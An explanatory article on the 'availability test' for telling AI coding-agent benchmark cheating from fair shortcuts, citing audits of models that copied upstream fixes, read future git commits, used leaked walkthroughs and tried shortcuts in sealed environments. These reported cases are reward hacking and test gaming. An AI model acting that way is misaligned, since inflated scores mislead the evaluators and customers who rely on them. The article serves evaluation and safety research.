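# Availability in Real Deployment as a Test for Shortcuts Taken by AI Agents

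## Agent tasks, graders and disputed shortcuts

The availability test is a proposed way to decide whether an AI agent cheated on a test task or solved it by an unplanned but fair route. The route counts as fair if the information or resource the agent used would also exist when people put the system to real use. Using a file of answers left on the test machine fails, because real bug reports don't come with one, while using a software library's manual passes, because working programmers have it too. The question comes up most in software engineering, where AI developers measure and train their models on thousands of old bugs from public projects, and the correct repairs for most of those bugs are already online.

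### What a task consists of

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which writes an answer and stops, an agent issues a command and uses the result to choose the next one. It may repeat this for fifty turns before submitting its work. A layer of software, called the scaffold or harness, carries the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the agent as the model and harness together, so a score measures their combined performance.

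A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare agents. Each task has an instruction, an environment (the files, programs and network access the agent starts with), tools for acting in that environment, and a grader, which is an automatic check of whether the agent passed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and at startups that build such tasks, give the example of a simulated copy of Airbnb. The agent is told to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks its final answer. In a software task, the environment contains a project's code with some failing tests, and the grader runs the tests to check whether they now pass.

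Evaluators usually keep a full record of each attempt, called the trajectory, which includes the messages, the commands and their results, and the model's reasoning where it is visible. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, for example, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Unit tests (short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns) grade only the outcome, so a repair the agent copied gets the same mark as one it worked out.

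Developers also use the same kind of task for training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make whatever led to a high score more likely. In *SWE-World* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. Training is also the larger use. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Some laboratories also train a model to imitate successful trajectories, including any shortcuts they contain.

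### Rewound repositories

Many coding tasks are built from a real project's past, and a few version control terms help explain how. A repository holds a project's files together with their earlier versions. A commit is one saved change to those files, with a date and a message. A branch is a separate line of commits that developers can work on in parallel and merge later. Git, the standard version control program, keeps a record of commits called the git history and copies it to every developer's machine. A pull request is a contributor's proposal that the maintainers merge a set of commits. The upstream project is the original public project, as opposed to a copy.

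In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the repository to its state before the fix, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix and pass after it. These "fail-to-pass" tests let a grader detect that the bug has been repaired. The filtering left 2,294 tasks.

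The agent receives the rewound code and the text of the bug report. The evaluator holds back the original human-written fix, known as the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compare what the agent sees to what a project maintainer would see before anyone had fixed the bug. When the agent submits its change, the grader runs the fail-to-pass tests and older tests that passed before the change and must still pass.

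A glimpse of the gold patch helps an agent greatly because much of the work is finding where to edit. An average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average gold patch edits about 33. An agent that has seen the patch skips this search and the rest of the work.

Later benchmarks kept the method and tried to clean up the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) drew 1,865 harder problems from 41 projects, 18 of them private codebases from startups, and had people rewrite the task descriptions and spell out the requirements. Developers build training tasks similarly. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes training environments made from real issues and their pull requests.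 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks mined from repository changes, with one automatic judge checking that the specification justifies what the tests demand and another checking that the tests enforce the requested behaviour. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) instead removes working code and has the agent write it again, although if the project is public the missing code is presumably still online.

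Rewinding a repository to an earlier date doesn't change what is available outside it. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, by Brand and Denain's count, and an agent with a network connection can download a current release of the same library with the fix already in it. Even without a connection, the git history on the test machine may still contain commits from after the rewind date if whoever built the task forgot to remove them.

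Neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro is still a sound measure of what the best models can do. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An audit of 138 problems that a model had often failed found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and every frontier model that the company probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. It attributes much of the trouble to the issues and pull requests behind the tasks, which people wrote to work with each other rather than to test anyone. Trajectories from both benchmarks remain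 useful as evidence about shortcuts, because the record of an agent's commands shows whether it fetched the repaired code, even if the tests were unfair.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Machine-learning researchers knew about the general problem long before coding agents existed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. In one example, the designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over. In reinforcement learning, the same problem is usually called reward hacking, and it occurs when a model settles on an unintended solution because that solution earns a high reward.

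An unplanned solution can be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win. They place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable ones from undesirable ones. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, although the customer would have been better off.

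The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses more specific terms for agent tests. In 2025 it searched its own past evaluations for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman sort what it found into two classes in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Solution contamination means the agent reached information that improperly reveals the solution. CAISI's fuller definition refers to what would be available in the realistic setting, which is the idea behind the availability test. Grader gaming means the agent exploited a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

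### Three actions on one bug

Suppose a bug in a date library makes the program crash when it adds one year to 29 February. A benchmark designer restores the library's code as it stood in March 2021, a week after a user reported the crash, and gives an agent the report, a command line and an internet connection. The hidden tests expect the answer 28 February.

The agent might read in the library's manual that the library moves impossible dates back to the last day of the month, and write a fix that follows this rule. Hardly anyone would object, because the agent would still have to find and change the faulty function, and any programmer working on the bug at the time could have read the same manual.

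The agent might instead list every commit in the git history, notice one from April 2021 with the message "Fix leap-day addition", and copy the six lines that changed. The tests pass here as well. But no programmer working in March 2021 could have read that commit, and an agent facing a bug that nobody has fixed yet will find no such commit to copy.

Or the agent might search the web and find a 2019 blog post about the same mistake in a different library, with sample code that it adapts. People will disagree about this case. Programmers often work this way, and the post predates the bug report, but it supplied the idea and part of the code. If the designer wanted to know whether the model could work out the repair by reasoning, the result no longer shows that. The date also matters, because a post written in 2022, after its author had read the library's own fix, would effectively give the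 agent the April commit.

The grader awards a pass in every case, but how evaluators classify these passes affects both the score and training. A score built partly on copied fixes overstates how well the agent will do on a bug that is still open. In training, a model that receives full reward for using the April commit is more likely to look for such commits next time.

### Why the instruction often leaves it open

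The natural first step is to check what the agent was told. There was little to check in the earliest SWE-bench experiments, because Jimenez and colleagues put the bug report and some retrieved files into a single prompt and asked for a patch. The model had no command line, so it could not search the git history, and the difficulty arose only once agents had tools.

Task instructions do not always say which shortcuts are forbidden. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training software agents, prints its system prompt in full. The prompt instructs the agent to resolve the issue by editing the source files, lists five tools (one of which runs arbitrary shell commands), and asks it to read carefully, edit minimally and run the tests before submitting. It contains no rule about the git history, other copies of the code or the web, and its wording does not distinguish the manual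 from the April commit. A human colleague given the same request would be expected to look for an existing fix first, though one could argue that "resolve the issue" implies doing the work oneself.

Written rules can also be too loose or too strict. CAISI found both errors in its own prompts, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. On Cybench, a set of old hacking-competition puzzles, the prompt did not forbid looking up published walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, where the agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability, the prompt confined agents to the material provided, although CAISI's staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI has since rewritten that rule to allow the source code and forbid published analyses of the vulnerability.

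Evaluators run the same benchmark under different conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed, while other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI's staff found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so they learned of the difference by reading trajectories that the other evaluators had posted. Whether an agent could reach the blog post in the example would therefore depend on which laboratory ran the benchmark.

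In NIST's *Background*, CAISI takes the position that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, rather than on whether a rule was broken or what the model understood. That standard is sensible for the April commit, where the intent is obvious. It helps less with the blog post, because a designer who never thought about blog posts may have had no intent regarding them.

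## How the availability test reaches a verdict

Even when the designer's intent is unclear, an evaluator can ask whether a programmer working on the bug would have had the blog post. CAISI came closest to an official wording of this question in November 2025, when it defined solution contamination as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond "what would be available in the realistic setting" that the evaluation imitates. CAISI's example is a future commit in a SWE-bench Verified repository, which an agent fixing real software could not see.

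### Intended access and realistic access

Taken literally, the definition counts information as contamination only if the evaluator did not intend the agent to have it and it would not be available in the realistic setting. A future commit meets both conditions, and so does a leaked answer key (a file holding a benchmark's expected answers or reference solution). Other information meets only one.

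Using a published analysis of a software vulnerability can be realistic even when an evaluation's designers don't intend it. People who work on known vulnerabilities can often read such analyses, but CAISI's revised rules for CVE-Bench forbid agents to look them up. Under the literal definition, an agent that reads one breaks a rule without contaminating its solution. CAISI could reply that it wants to test how agents handle vulnerabilities too new to have a public analysis, in which case using one would also be unrealistic. The rule doesn't specify that setting, so the definition alone can't settle whether the solution is contaminated. NIST reports that in the same revision CAISI lifted its earlier ban on the target's source code for the sake of realism.

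Benchmark designers can also deliberately give agents information that they wouldn't have in real deployment. For example, the rewritten task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro are more explicit than most real bug reports. An agent that reads them isn't cheating, although it may score higher than it would on ordinary reports. An evaluator who asked only whether information would be available in deployment would have to fail every agent that read these descriptions. The test should therefore apply only to shortcuts, meaning routes that skip some of the work the designer wanted done. It still depends partly on the designer's intent, because recognising a shortcut requires some idea of the intended work.

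Hamin and Edelman also give a broader definition of evaluation cheating that includes grader gaming. Under this definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, making the measurement invalid. It does not depend on availability, because the availability test covers only one kind of cheating, in which an agent obtains something it should not have had.

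### Versions based on dates and on content

A simpler version of the test uses only a date. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, used a language model to judge trajectories from SWE-bench Verified. The instructions printed in the paper told the model to classify reading past commits as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak. Gui (2026) applies nearly the same rule in *Coding or Cheating?*, allowing an agent to work from the task, the repository at the given commit and the history that led up to it.

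Dates are fairly easy to check. The judge in *FrogNano* compares the date of a retrieved commit with that of the starting commit before it considers weaker clues, such as issue numbers. Django, a web framework, numbers its pull requests and bug tickets separately, so a commit that cites ticket 32314 may be older than pull request 14311.

Checking dates does not catch the use of an answer key, because nobody working on a real bug has one at any date. Gui therefore also counts information "that encodes the answer itself" as a sign of reward hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces guidance from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for agents with web access: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." Under this guidance, an agent may read a library's documentation and write its own implementation. It fails if it retrieves the reference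 solution, even if it then rewords that solution or also does real work of its own.

### Why real use is the standard

People mostly want a benchmark score so they can predict how an agent will do on other tasks. NIST uses the term external validity for whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 old bugs, and 20 of those passes depended on copying the upstream fix (the repair that the project's maintainers published). On 100 similar bugs that nobody has fixed yet, the agent should pass about 60. If the 20 passes had depended on the library's manual instead, it should still pass about 80, because the manual will still be available.

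By the same reasoning, an evaluation can take too much away from an agent. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe shortcuts they found while evaluating models at the AI company Poolside. They are reluctant to block the web outright because their users' agents search it as part of their work. An agent denied manuals that its users have would presumably score too low. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, also accepts that broad access may be part of the task, but sees a problem when that access "changes what the score means".

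NIST is also concerned about fairness between models. An open loophole puts a model that follows the intent of its instructions at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. The availability test addresses this concern less directly, because a loophole that exists in real use can distort a comparison just as badly.

### The steps

An evaluator who wants to apply the test to a recorded pass can proceed as follows.

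1. Name the resource the agent used.
2. Fix the reference deployment, which is the real use, with its user, date and access rights, that the score should predict.
3. Ask whether the resource would exist in that deployment and whether the agent could reach it.
4. Check that the resource contributed to the pass.
5. Give the verdict. The pass fails the test if the resource contributed and would not have been available.

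The resource is what a command returned, since the same command can return very different things. CAISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had searched a repository's history for a string connected with the tests for the issue it was working on. The search returned a future commit that changed related test logic, but the model did not see the accepted fix in any of the runs CAISI examined. Calling the resource "the git history" would not show whether the model saw related test changes or the fix itself, and it would group future commits with past ones that any developer could read.

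The verdict also depends on the purpose of the task. Gui tested nine models on 20 tasks from large open-source projects, with the network blocked and all future commits removed, and recorded what they tried. Gui generally treats a search through the machine's installed packages as a serious warning sign, because the agent may be looking for a newer copy of the code. But one task was to fix a build failure in the video software FFmpeg. Looking at installed packages is part of that job, so Gui treats those searches as ordinary engineering.

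One trajectory in *FrogNano* contains both a legitimate and an illegitimate lookup. The agent was fixing a Django bug in how database queries group their results. It first read an older commit on the same subject, which the judge accepted as part of the project's past. It later requested the files of pull request 14122 from GitHub. That number appears in the benchmark task's name, and the response contained both the upstream fix and the changes to the hidden tests. The agent submitted the same fix and passed. Both sources came from the project's own record, but only the older commit would have been available to someone fixing the bug at the time.

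Identifying the deployment is difficult because a benchmark rarely states whose work it imitates or on what date. This section assumes for now that it imitates a programmer working on the bug just before the bug was fixed. Whether a repair existed and whether the agent could have reached it are then separate questions. A contributor may already have written the repair on a private laptop that day, but an agent working for someone else could not have read it. If a colleague had instead pushed a half-finished repair to a shared branch, an agent that found it there would have done what a careful programmer would do, and the test should accept the result.

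### A file in the world and an answer to the user's problem

An upstream fix may be available in real use, since it is on a public website and real agents have web access, but that doesn't mean an agent that copies it from the web should pass.

The file is available, but it fixes an old Django bug, and a user who asks an agent to repair a different, open bug needs a fix that doesn't exist yet. So the evaluator has to ask whether a user with a new problem will have an equivalent resource, one that helps with that problem as this file helped with the benchmark task. Users will usually have an equivalent of a library's manual, since the library they are using probably has one too. They usually won't have a finished and accepted repair of their exact problem, unless they are merely behind on updates.

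Asking whether a resource would have a counterpart in real deployment is less decisive when the resource resembles the answer but isn't the answer itself. Adams and colleagues describe a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in which an agent had to reproduce a path tracer, a program that renders images by simulating light. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small path tracer published on its author's website. The task had drawn on smallpt without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss the search as cheating, because relating a problem to similar solved ones is an important engineering skill.

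They are right about the skill, since programmers can find related programs for a great many problems, and some counterpart would probably exist in real use. But smallpt was unusually close to this task because whoever designed the task had started from it. A user's own problem isn't usually based on a published program in this way, so the nearest related program would usually be less similar. The test therefore supports accepting the search while doubting that it would work as well in deployment.

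### Whether the resource contributed

Evaluators disagree about how to judge an agent that obtains an answer but does not use it. *FrogNano* records separately whether a violation was present and whether it was effective. Obtaining the hidden tests is a violation even if the agent never uses them, but it is effective only if it could plausibly have changed the reward. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of how agents exploit software benchmarks, is stricter. It counts any attempt to reach the upstream repository or future commits as cheating, even if the agent only wants to check a solution it has already written, and it separately records whether the attempt succeeded.

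The strict rule suits research on what agents are inclined to do, but it is too strict for the availability test. The test concerns whether a pass would recur in real use, and neither an unused file nor a search that returns nothing affects that. Artificial Analysis tells its judges that a blocked request or an empty result is not itself an answer, and that they should still examine how the agent found its solution. In Gui's sealed environment, nearly every model searched for the fix, which was not there. Those searches show a tendency in the models but do not undermine any solution they worked out afterwards.

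Deciding whether a resource contributed takes some judgement, because an agent may read a fix and then write something different that it would not have thought of otherwise. When the evidence is ambiguous, *FrogNano* instructs its judge to answer "unclear", on the grounds that a false accusation is worse than an abstention. An evaluator using the availability test can do the same.

### Expose, Exploit, Mislead

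*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a loophole to a misleading score into three steps. Expose means the test setup makes score-relevant information or control available, although the task should require some other ability. Exploit means the agent uses that information or control to obtain or improve its score. Mislead means the reported score overstates the ability the task was meant to test. An exposed file does not invalidate a run if the agent never opens it, or if opening it has no effect on what the agent submits.

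To measure the last link, Shao and colleagues define a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The gap between them, G, is the score inflation. In one example, a program must work out from data which variables cause which others. The software that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. One solution used this order by letting each variable be caused only by variables earlier in the list. It scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, so G is 0.621. The resource here was a regularity in the data rather than a file, but it still fails the availability test because columns of real data don't normally arrive in causal order.

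Calculating G requires a credible value for S_intended. An evaluator can get one by rerunning the task with the shortcut removed or by comparing the run with one that never had access to it. If no such comparison exists, Shao and colleagues report the shortcut without a number. The share of passes that involved copying cannot replace this comparison, because an agent may copy an answer it could have worked out. Jain found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro, but its score fell by only 14 points once Cursor sealed the git history and restricted the web.

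The availability test supplies a criterion for the Expose link. Nearly everything on a test machine is available to the agent, so the evaluator needs a way to pick out the things that shouldn't count. One way is to check whether they would be absent in real use. The check on contribution corresponds to Exploit. The test doesn't measure G, so failing it shows that the agent's pass on the task is poor evidence, but not how many points the whole score would lose.

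Shao and colleagues instead hold that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to succeed, whether or not the shortcut would exist in real use. They also include failures in which the agent exploits nothing. In WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, an empty submission received full marks, a gap of 1.00. The availability test doesn't apply to this case because there is no resource whose availability could be checked.

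### The pytest-6202 task

A task from SWE-bench Verified shows the steps on a single bug. When a test's name contained a dot followed by an opening square bracket, pytest, a Python program that runs other programs' tests, dropped the dot from the heading of its failure report. The upstream fix removed the text replacement that caused this. In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported in *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*, an issue on SWE-bench's public tracker, that a Claude model working on the task had listed all the commits in the repository, which exposed the later fix.

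In the reference deployment, a contributor to pytest works in a normal copy of the repository before the fix exists. The table covers the recorded listing and two other things an agent might do on the same task.

| Step | Reading past commits | Reading the documentation | Listing all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | An older commit that touched the faulty line | An explanation of how pytest names tests | The later commit that fixed the bug |
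| Available to the contributor? | Yes, in any full copy of the repository | Yes, in the edition of that date | No, nobody had written it |
| Contribution to the pass | May explain why the replacement is there | Shows what the correct heading should be | Gives the repair |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Reading past commits is the simplest case. An agent that wonders whether it can safely delete the replacement has good reason to look up when and why someone added it, and programmers do this constantly. Even if the agent passed only because it read the older commit, the contributor would have had the same help.

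The documentation passes the availability test, but it matters which copy the agent reads. The copy inside the rewound repository dates from the right time. The copy on pytest's website describes current releases and includes a changelog of bugs fixed since then. If an agent opens the website to learn about test names and comes across an entry describing this repair, it has received future information, meaning material created after the moment in which the task is set. If that entry helped the agent find the faulty line, its passing result fails the availability test.

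Listing all commits fails the test because the list included a commit that the contributor could not have had. An ordinary listing of the git history shows the current commit and its ancestors, while the option for all branches also shows commits elsewhere in the repository. Gui classes routine use of this option as honest work, even when it shows later commits, because programmers use it all the time and the later commits are not its direct target. That is a reasonable judgement about the agent's conduct, but the availability test applies to the pass, which depended on the unavailable commit whether or not the agent went looking for it.

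The verdict assumes that the listing contributed to the pass. If the agent had already found and deleted the replacement before it ran the command, the pass should stand. The order of events in the trajectory is better evidence of this than a comparison of the agent's change with the upstream fix, because the repair is so small that two people working independently could easily write the same one. If an agent had been searching the wrong files, saw the later commit and then went straight to the right function, it probably succeeded because of the commit.

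### False passes and false fails

The test gives a false pass when it accepts an illegitimate shortcut and a false fail when it rejects a legitimate action. Calling a verdict false requires some other standard of legitimacy, such as what the user permitted or which ability the designer wanted to measure.

An example from Shao and colleagues is probably a false pass. In discover_sorting, a task from the benchmark AutoLab, the agent had to produce a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task description mentioned a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution with no sign of a search of its own, and the grader gave it full marks. An engineer who needed such a network should use the published one, so the submission passes the availability test. But the task's name suggests that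 the designer wanted to know whether the agent could discover a good network, and the score doesn't measure that.

False fails often come from applying the steps carelessly. An evaluator who names the resource as "the git history" will reject an agent for reading an old commit. An evaluator who doesn't check whether the resource contributed to the solution will reject an agent that solved the bug and listed the commits afterwards. Even a careful evaluator would produce some false fails, such as failing an agent for relying on a hint that the designer deliberately put in the task but real users would not have.

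For some actions, there is no agreed standard for deciding whether the test's verdict is wrong. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, had nine judges review agents' trajectories. In one case the agent had read the source code of libraries the program depended on, and five judges called this cheating while four called it legitimate. Strict instructions to the judges risked penalising fair reverse engineering, while loose ones risked missing real violations. The availability test would accept reading the libraries' code, because many programmers have it on their machines, but would reject reading the program's own source if a user asking for such a rebuild would not have it. The judges who objected might still disagree, because an agent can learn a lot about a program from the libraries it uses.

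## Future commits and leaked answer keys

The ProgramBench judges disagreed about library code, but few evaluators would defend an agent that copied the fix from a later commit or read the expected answers in a benchmark's files. Both shortcuts fail the availability test, because someone with an unsolved problem has no later commit or answer key to consult. Several groups have measured how often agents take these shortcuts, and their results range from almost never to most of a model's passes. The rate depends heavily on the model, whether solutions to the tasks are already public, and what the agent can access from the test machine.

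### Early counts

CAISI found few such solutions when it searched its old evaluation logs in 2025. Each model had attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. OpenAI's o3 solved two of them after reading a newer version of the library it had to fix, and CAISI found no such solutions from the other models, which included GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Sometimes o3 requested the current code from GitHub. It also installed the latest release with pip, the usual installer for Python packages, and read its source. Blocking only GitHub would still let an agent get the newer code through pip.

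On Cybench, an agent attacks a program or examines files until it finds a secret string called the flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online walkthrough to solve one of the 40 puzzles, and one case in which o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched its text for the letters that mark a flag and submitted the string it found. Competitors and organisers post these walkthroughs after a competition ends, so nobody could have used one while competing. CAISI's staff confirmed the cases by hand but warned that their search tool may have missed others.

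### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

In June 2026, Cursor published an audit of a newer model that found far more copying. Jain writes that the company built an agent to read 731 trajectories of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, apparently one for each of the benchmark's public tasks. The model ran at Max, its highest reasoning setting. The auditing agent saw the problem statement and the whole trajectory, but not whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer.

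In 57% of the trajectories, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the future commit in the git history on the test machine. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the attempts that passed.

Some of the recorded commands are fairly unambiguous. On a task from Apache Druid, a database, Opus 4.8 queried GitHub for the files changed in pull request 14092 and printed their names. With the names alone, it could have skipped searching for the right place to edit, and GitHub's response also contained the changes themselves. On another task, Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, displayed the commit that fixed the bug and then ran a Git command to apply that commit to the current code.

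Evaluators already knew about the leak through git history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) notes that future commits leaked first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-bench Pro, and Gui cites further reports from Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commits from the machine images they distribute (saved copies of complete test environments). Cursor had downloaded its images before then, and old copies of a benchmark can keep leaking after the maintainers fix it.

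A model won't necessarily use a leak on its machine. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores in the public SWE-bench Pro environments with scores in copies that had the same working files but no future commits or development branches. For several models, the difference was no larger than noise. This agrees with Cursor's finding that Opus 4.8 took far more fixes from the web than from the git history.

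### A bug that was already gone

One of Jain's cases involved a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The task came from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages. As an ordinary debugging step, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine. The machine's image dated from after the maintainers fixed the bug, so the installed copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the fix instead of working one out.

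Nobody should penalise an agent for running the installed program. But a working copy of jq was future information, even though it contained no readable repair, because a contributor in 2019 would have seen the bug. The agent learned from it that a search for the fix would probably succeed. If the agent had then repaired the code by itself, the pass should stand, since knowing that a fix exists doesn't reveal how to write it. The pass should not stand if the agent had run the working copy on difficult inputs to get the correct output, because the contributor had no working copy to consult.

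### What the copying was worth

To estimate the effect on scores, Cursor reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. It replaced the git history with a single commit before the agent started and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked network access, except through a proxy that let the agent install packages from approved registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

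If Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, those passes made up about 55 of its 87.1 points. It kept roughly 41 of those 55 points after the sealing. So on about three in four of the tasks where it had copied the answer, the model could apparently pass without looking it up, though it may have remembered some of these fixes from training.

Copying also changed the order of the models. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with the reasoning setting in brackets:

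| Model | Standard score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 ranks last of the five models on the standard score but second once the environment is sealed, while Composer 2.5 drops from second to last. A customer choosing between them by the standard score would have picked the weaker model, at least for bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models copy much more than older ones, but adds that OpenAI's GPT models don't show the same increase.

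Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, so Cursor is unlikely to have invented that result to promote it.

The more serious difficulty, which Jain acknowledges, is that the drop is only a proxy for score inflation. Sealing the environment also takes away legitimate help that a contributor would have had, namely the project's past commits, online documentation and old discussions of similar bugs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a similar policy and concedes that some bug reports link to pages or images that the agent then can't open. Its evaluators also forbid the two Git commands that show commits. If an agent's settings can't block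 these commands, the evaluators mark a successful run as failed when either one appears in the record. By the availability test, this rule wrongly fails an agent that used the command to read an old commit.

The proxy can also be wrong in the other direction. Cursor's agents could still install packages, and Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control, so an agent might have obtained a release containing the fix, as o3 did.

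Faulty tests further complicate the estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-bench Pro task from the OpenLibrary project that OpenAI judged to be broken. The task description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the description would fail, while one that copied the maintainers' code would pass. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from tasks like this, where copying made up for a bad test and doesn't show whether the model could have repaired the bug.

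Jain also reports that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor's prompt told it to keep working without stopping. The 14.1-point figure comes from one model under one set of instructions, so another evaluator should expect a different result.

### Attempts and successes in NVIDIA's study

*Shortcutting the Fix*, a September 2026 study by four NVIDIA researchers, is a useful check on Cursor's results because it covers different models and seals the machine differently. The researchers tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each model attempted every task three times with network access and three times without. In both conditions, the researchers removed future commits from the git history but let the agents read past ones.

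The same three models then served as judges. All three read each trajectory and settled on a verdict by majority vote, so each model also had a vote on its own attempts. They sorted shortcuts by where the agent looked for the solution:

- Upstream: the original project's code, issues or packages on the internet.
- Local Git: future commits on the test machine.
- Memory: code that the agent recalled from training and acted on.
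- Other: anything else, such as a newer copy of the library elsewhere on the disk.

A shortcut counted as successful only if it obtained information that plausibly helped. The researchers used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 repositories. The tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual come from old bugs whose fixes are public, while DeepSWE's designers wrote new tasks. The first three columns of figures below are shares of the attempts made with network access and ordinary instructions.

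| Benchmark and model | Tried a shortcut (%) | Shortcut succeeded (%) | Passed with its help (%) | Pass rate with network (%) | Pass rate without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, DeepSeek | 60.7 | 43.8 | 35.7 | 80.6 | 71.2 |
| Multilingual, GLM | 84.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 | 87.7 | 75.1 |
| Multilingual, Qwen | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 89.6 | 76.9 |
| DeepSWE, DeepSeek | 89.1 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
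| DeepSWE, GLM | 55.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSWE, Qwen | 74.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 62.2 | 57.8 |

All three models tried shortcuts in more than half of their attempts on both benchmarks, but the shortcuts succeeded far less often on DeepSWE. DeepSWE resembles real deployment on an open bug because nobody has published a fix that an agent could find on GitHub. Most of the shortcuts there failed, as the reasoning behind the availability test would predict.

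Disconnecting the network did little to stop agents from trying shortcuts. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they still tried one in 58.7% to 91.0% of attempts, and they searched the git history more often than before. Those searches never succeeded, because the future commits were gone. Most of the shortcuts that still worked used code the agents recalled. Gui recorded an example of this behavior on an FFmpeg task in a similarly sealed environment. The agent recalled that the project had a fix, tried to download the current code, then checked whether Git's list of branches and tags pointed to later commits. When it found nothing, it began designing a repair from the code it had.

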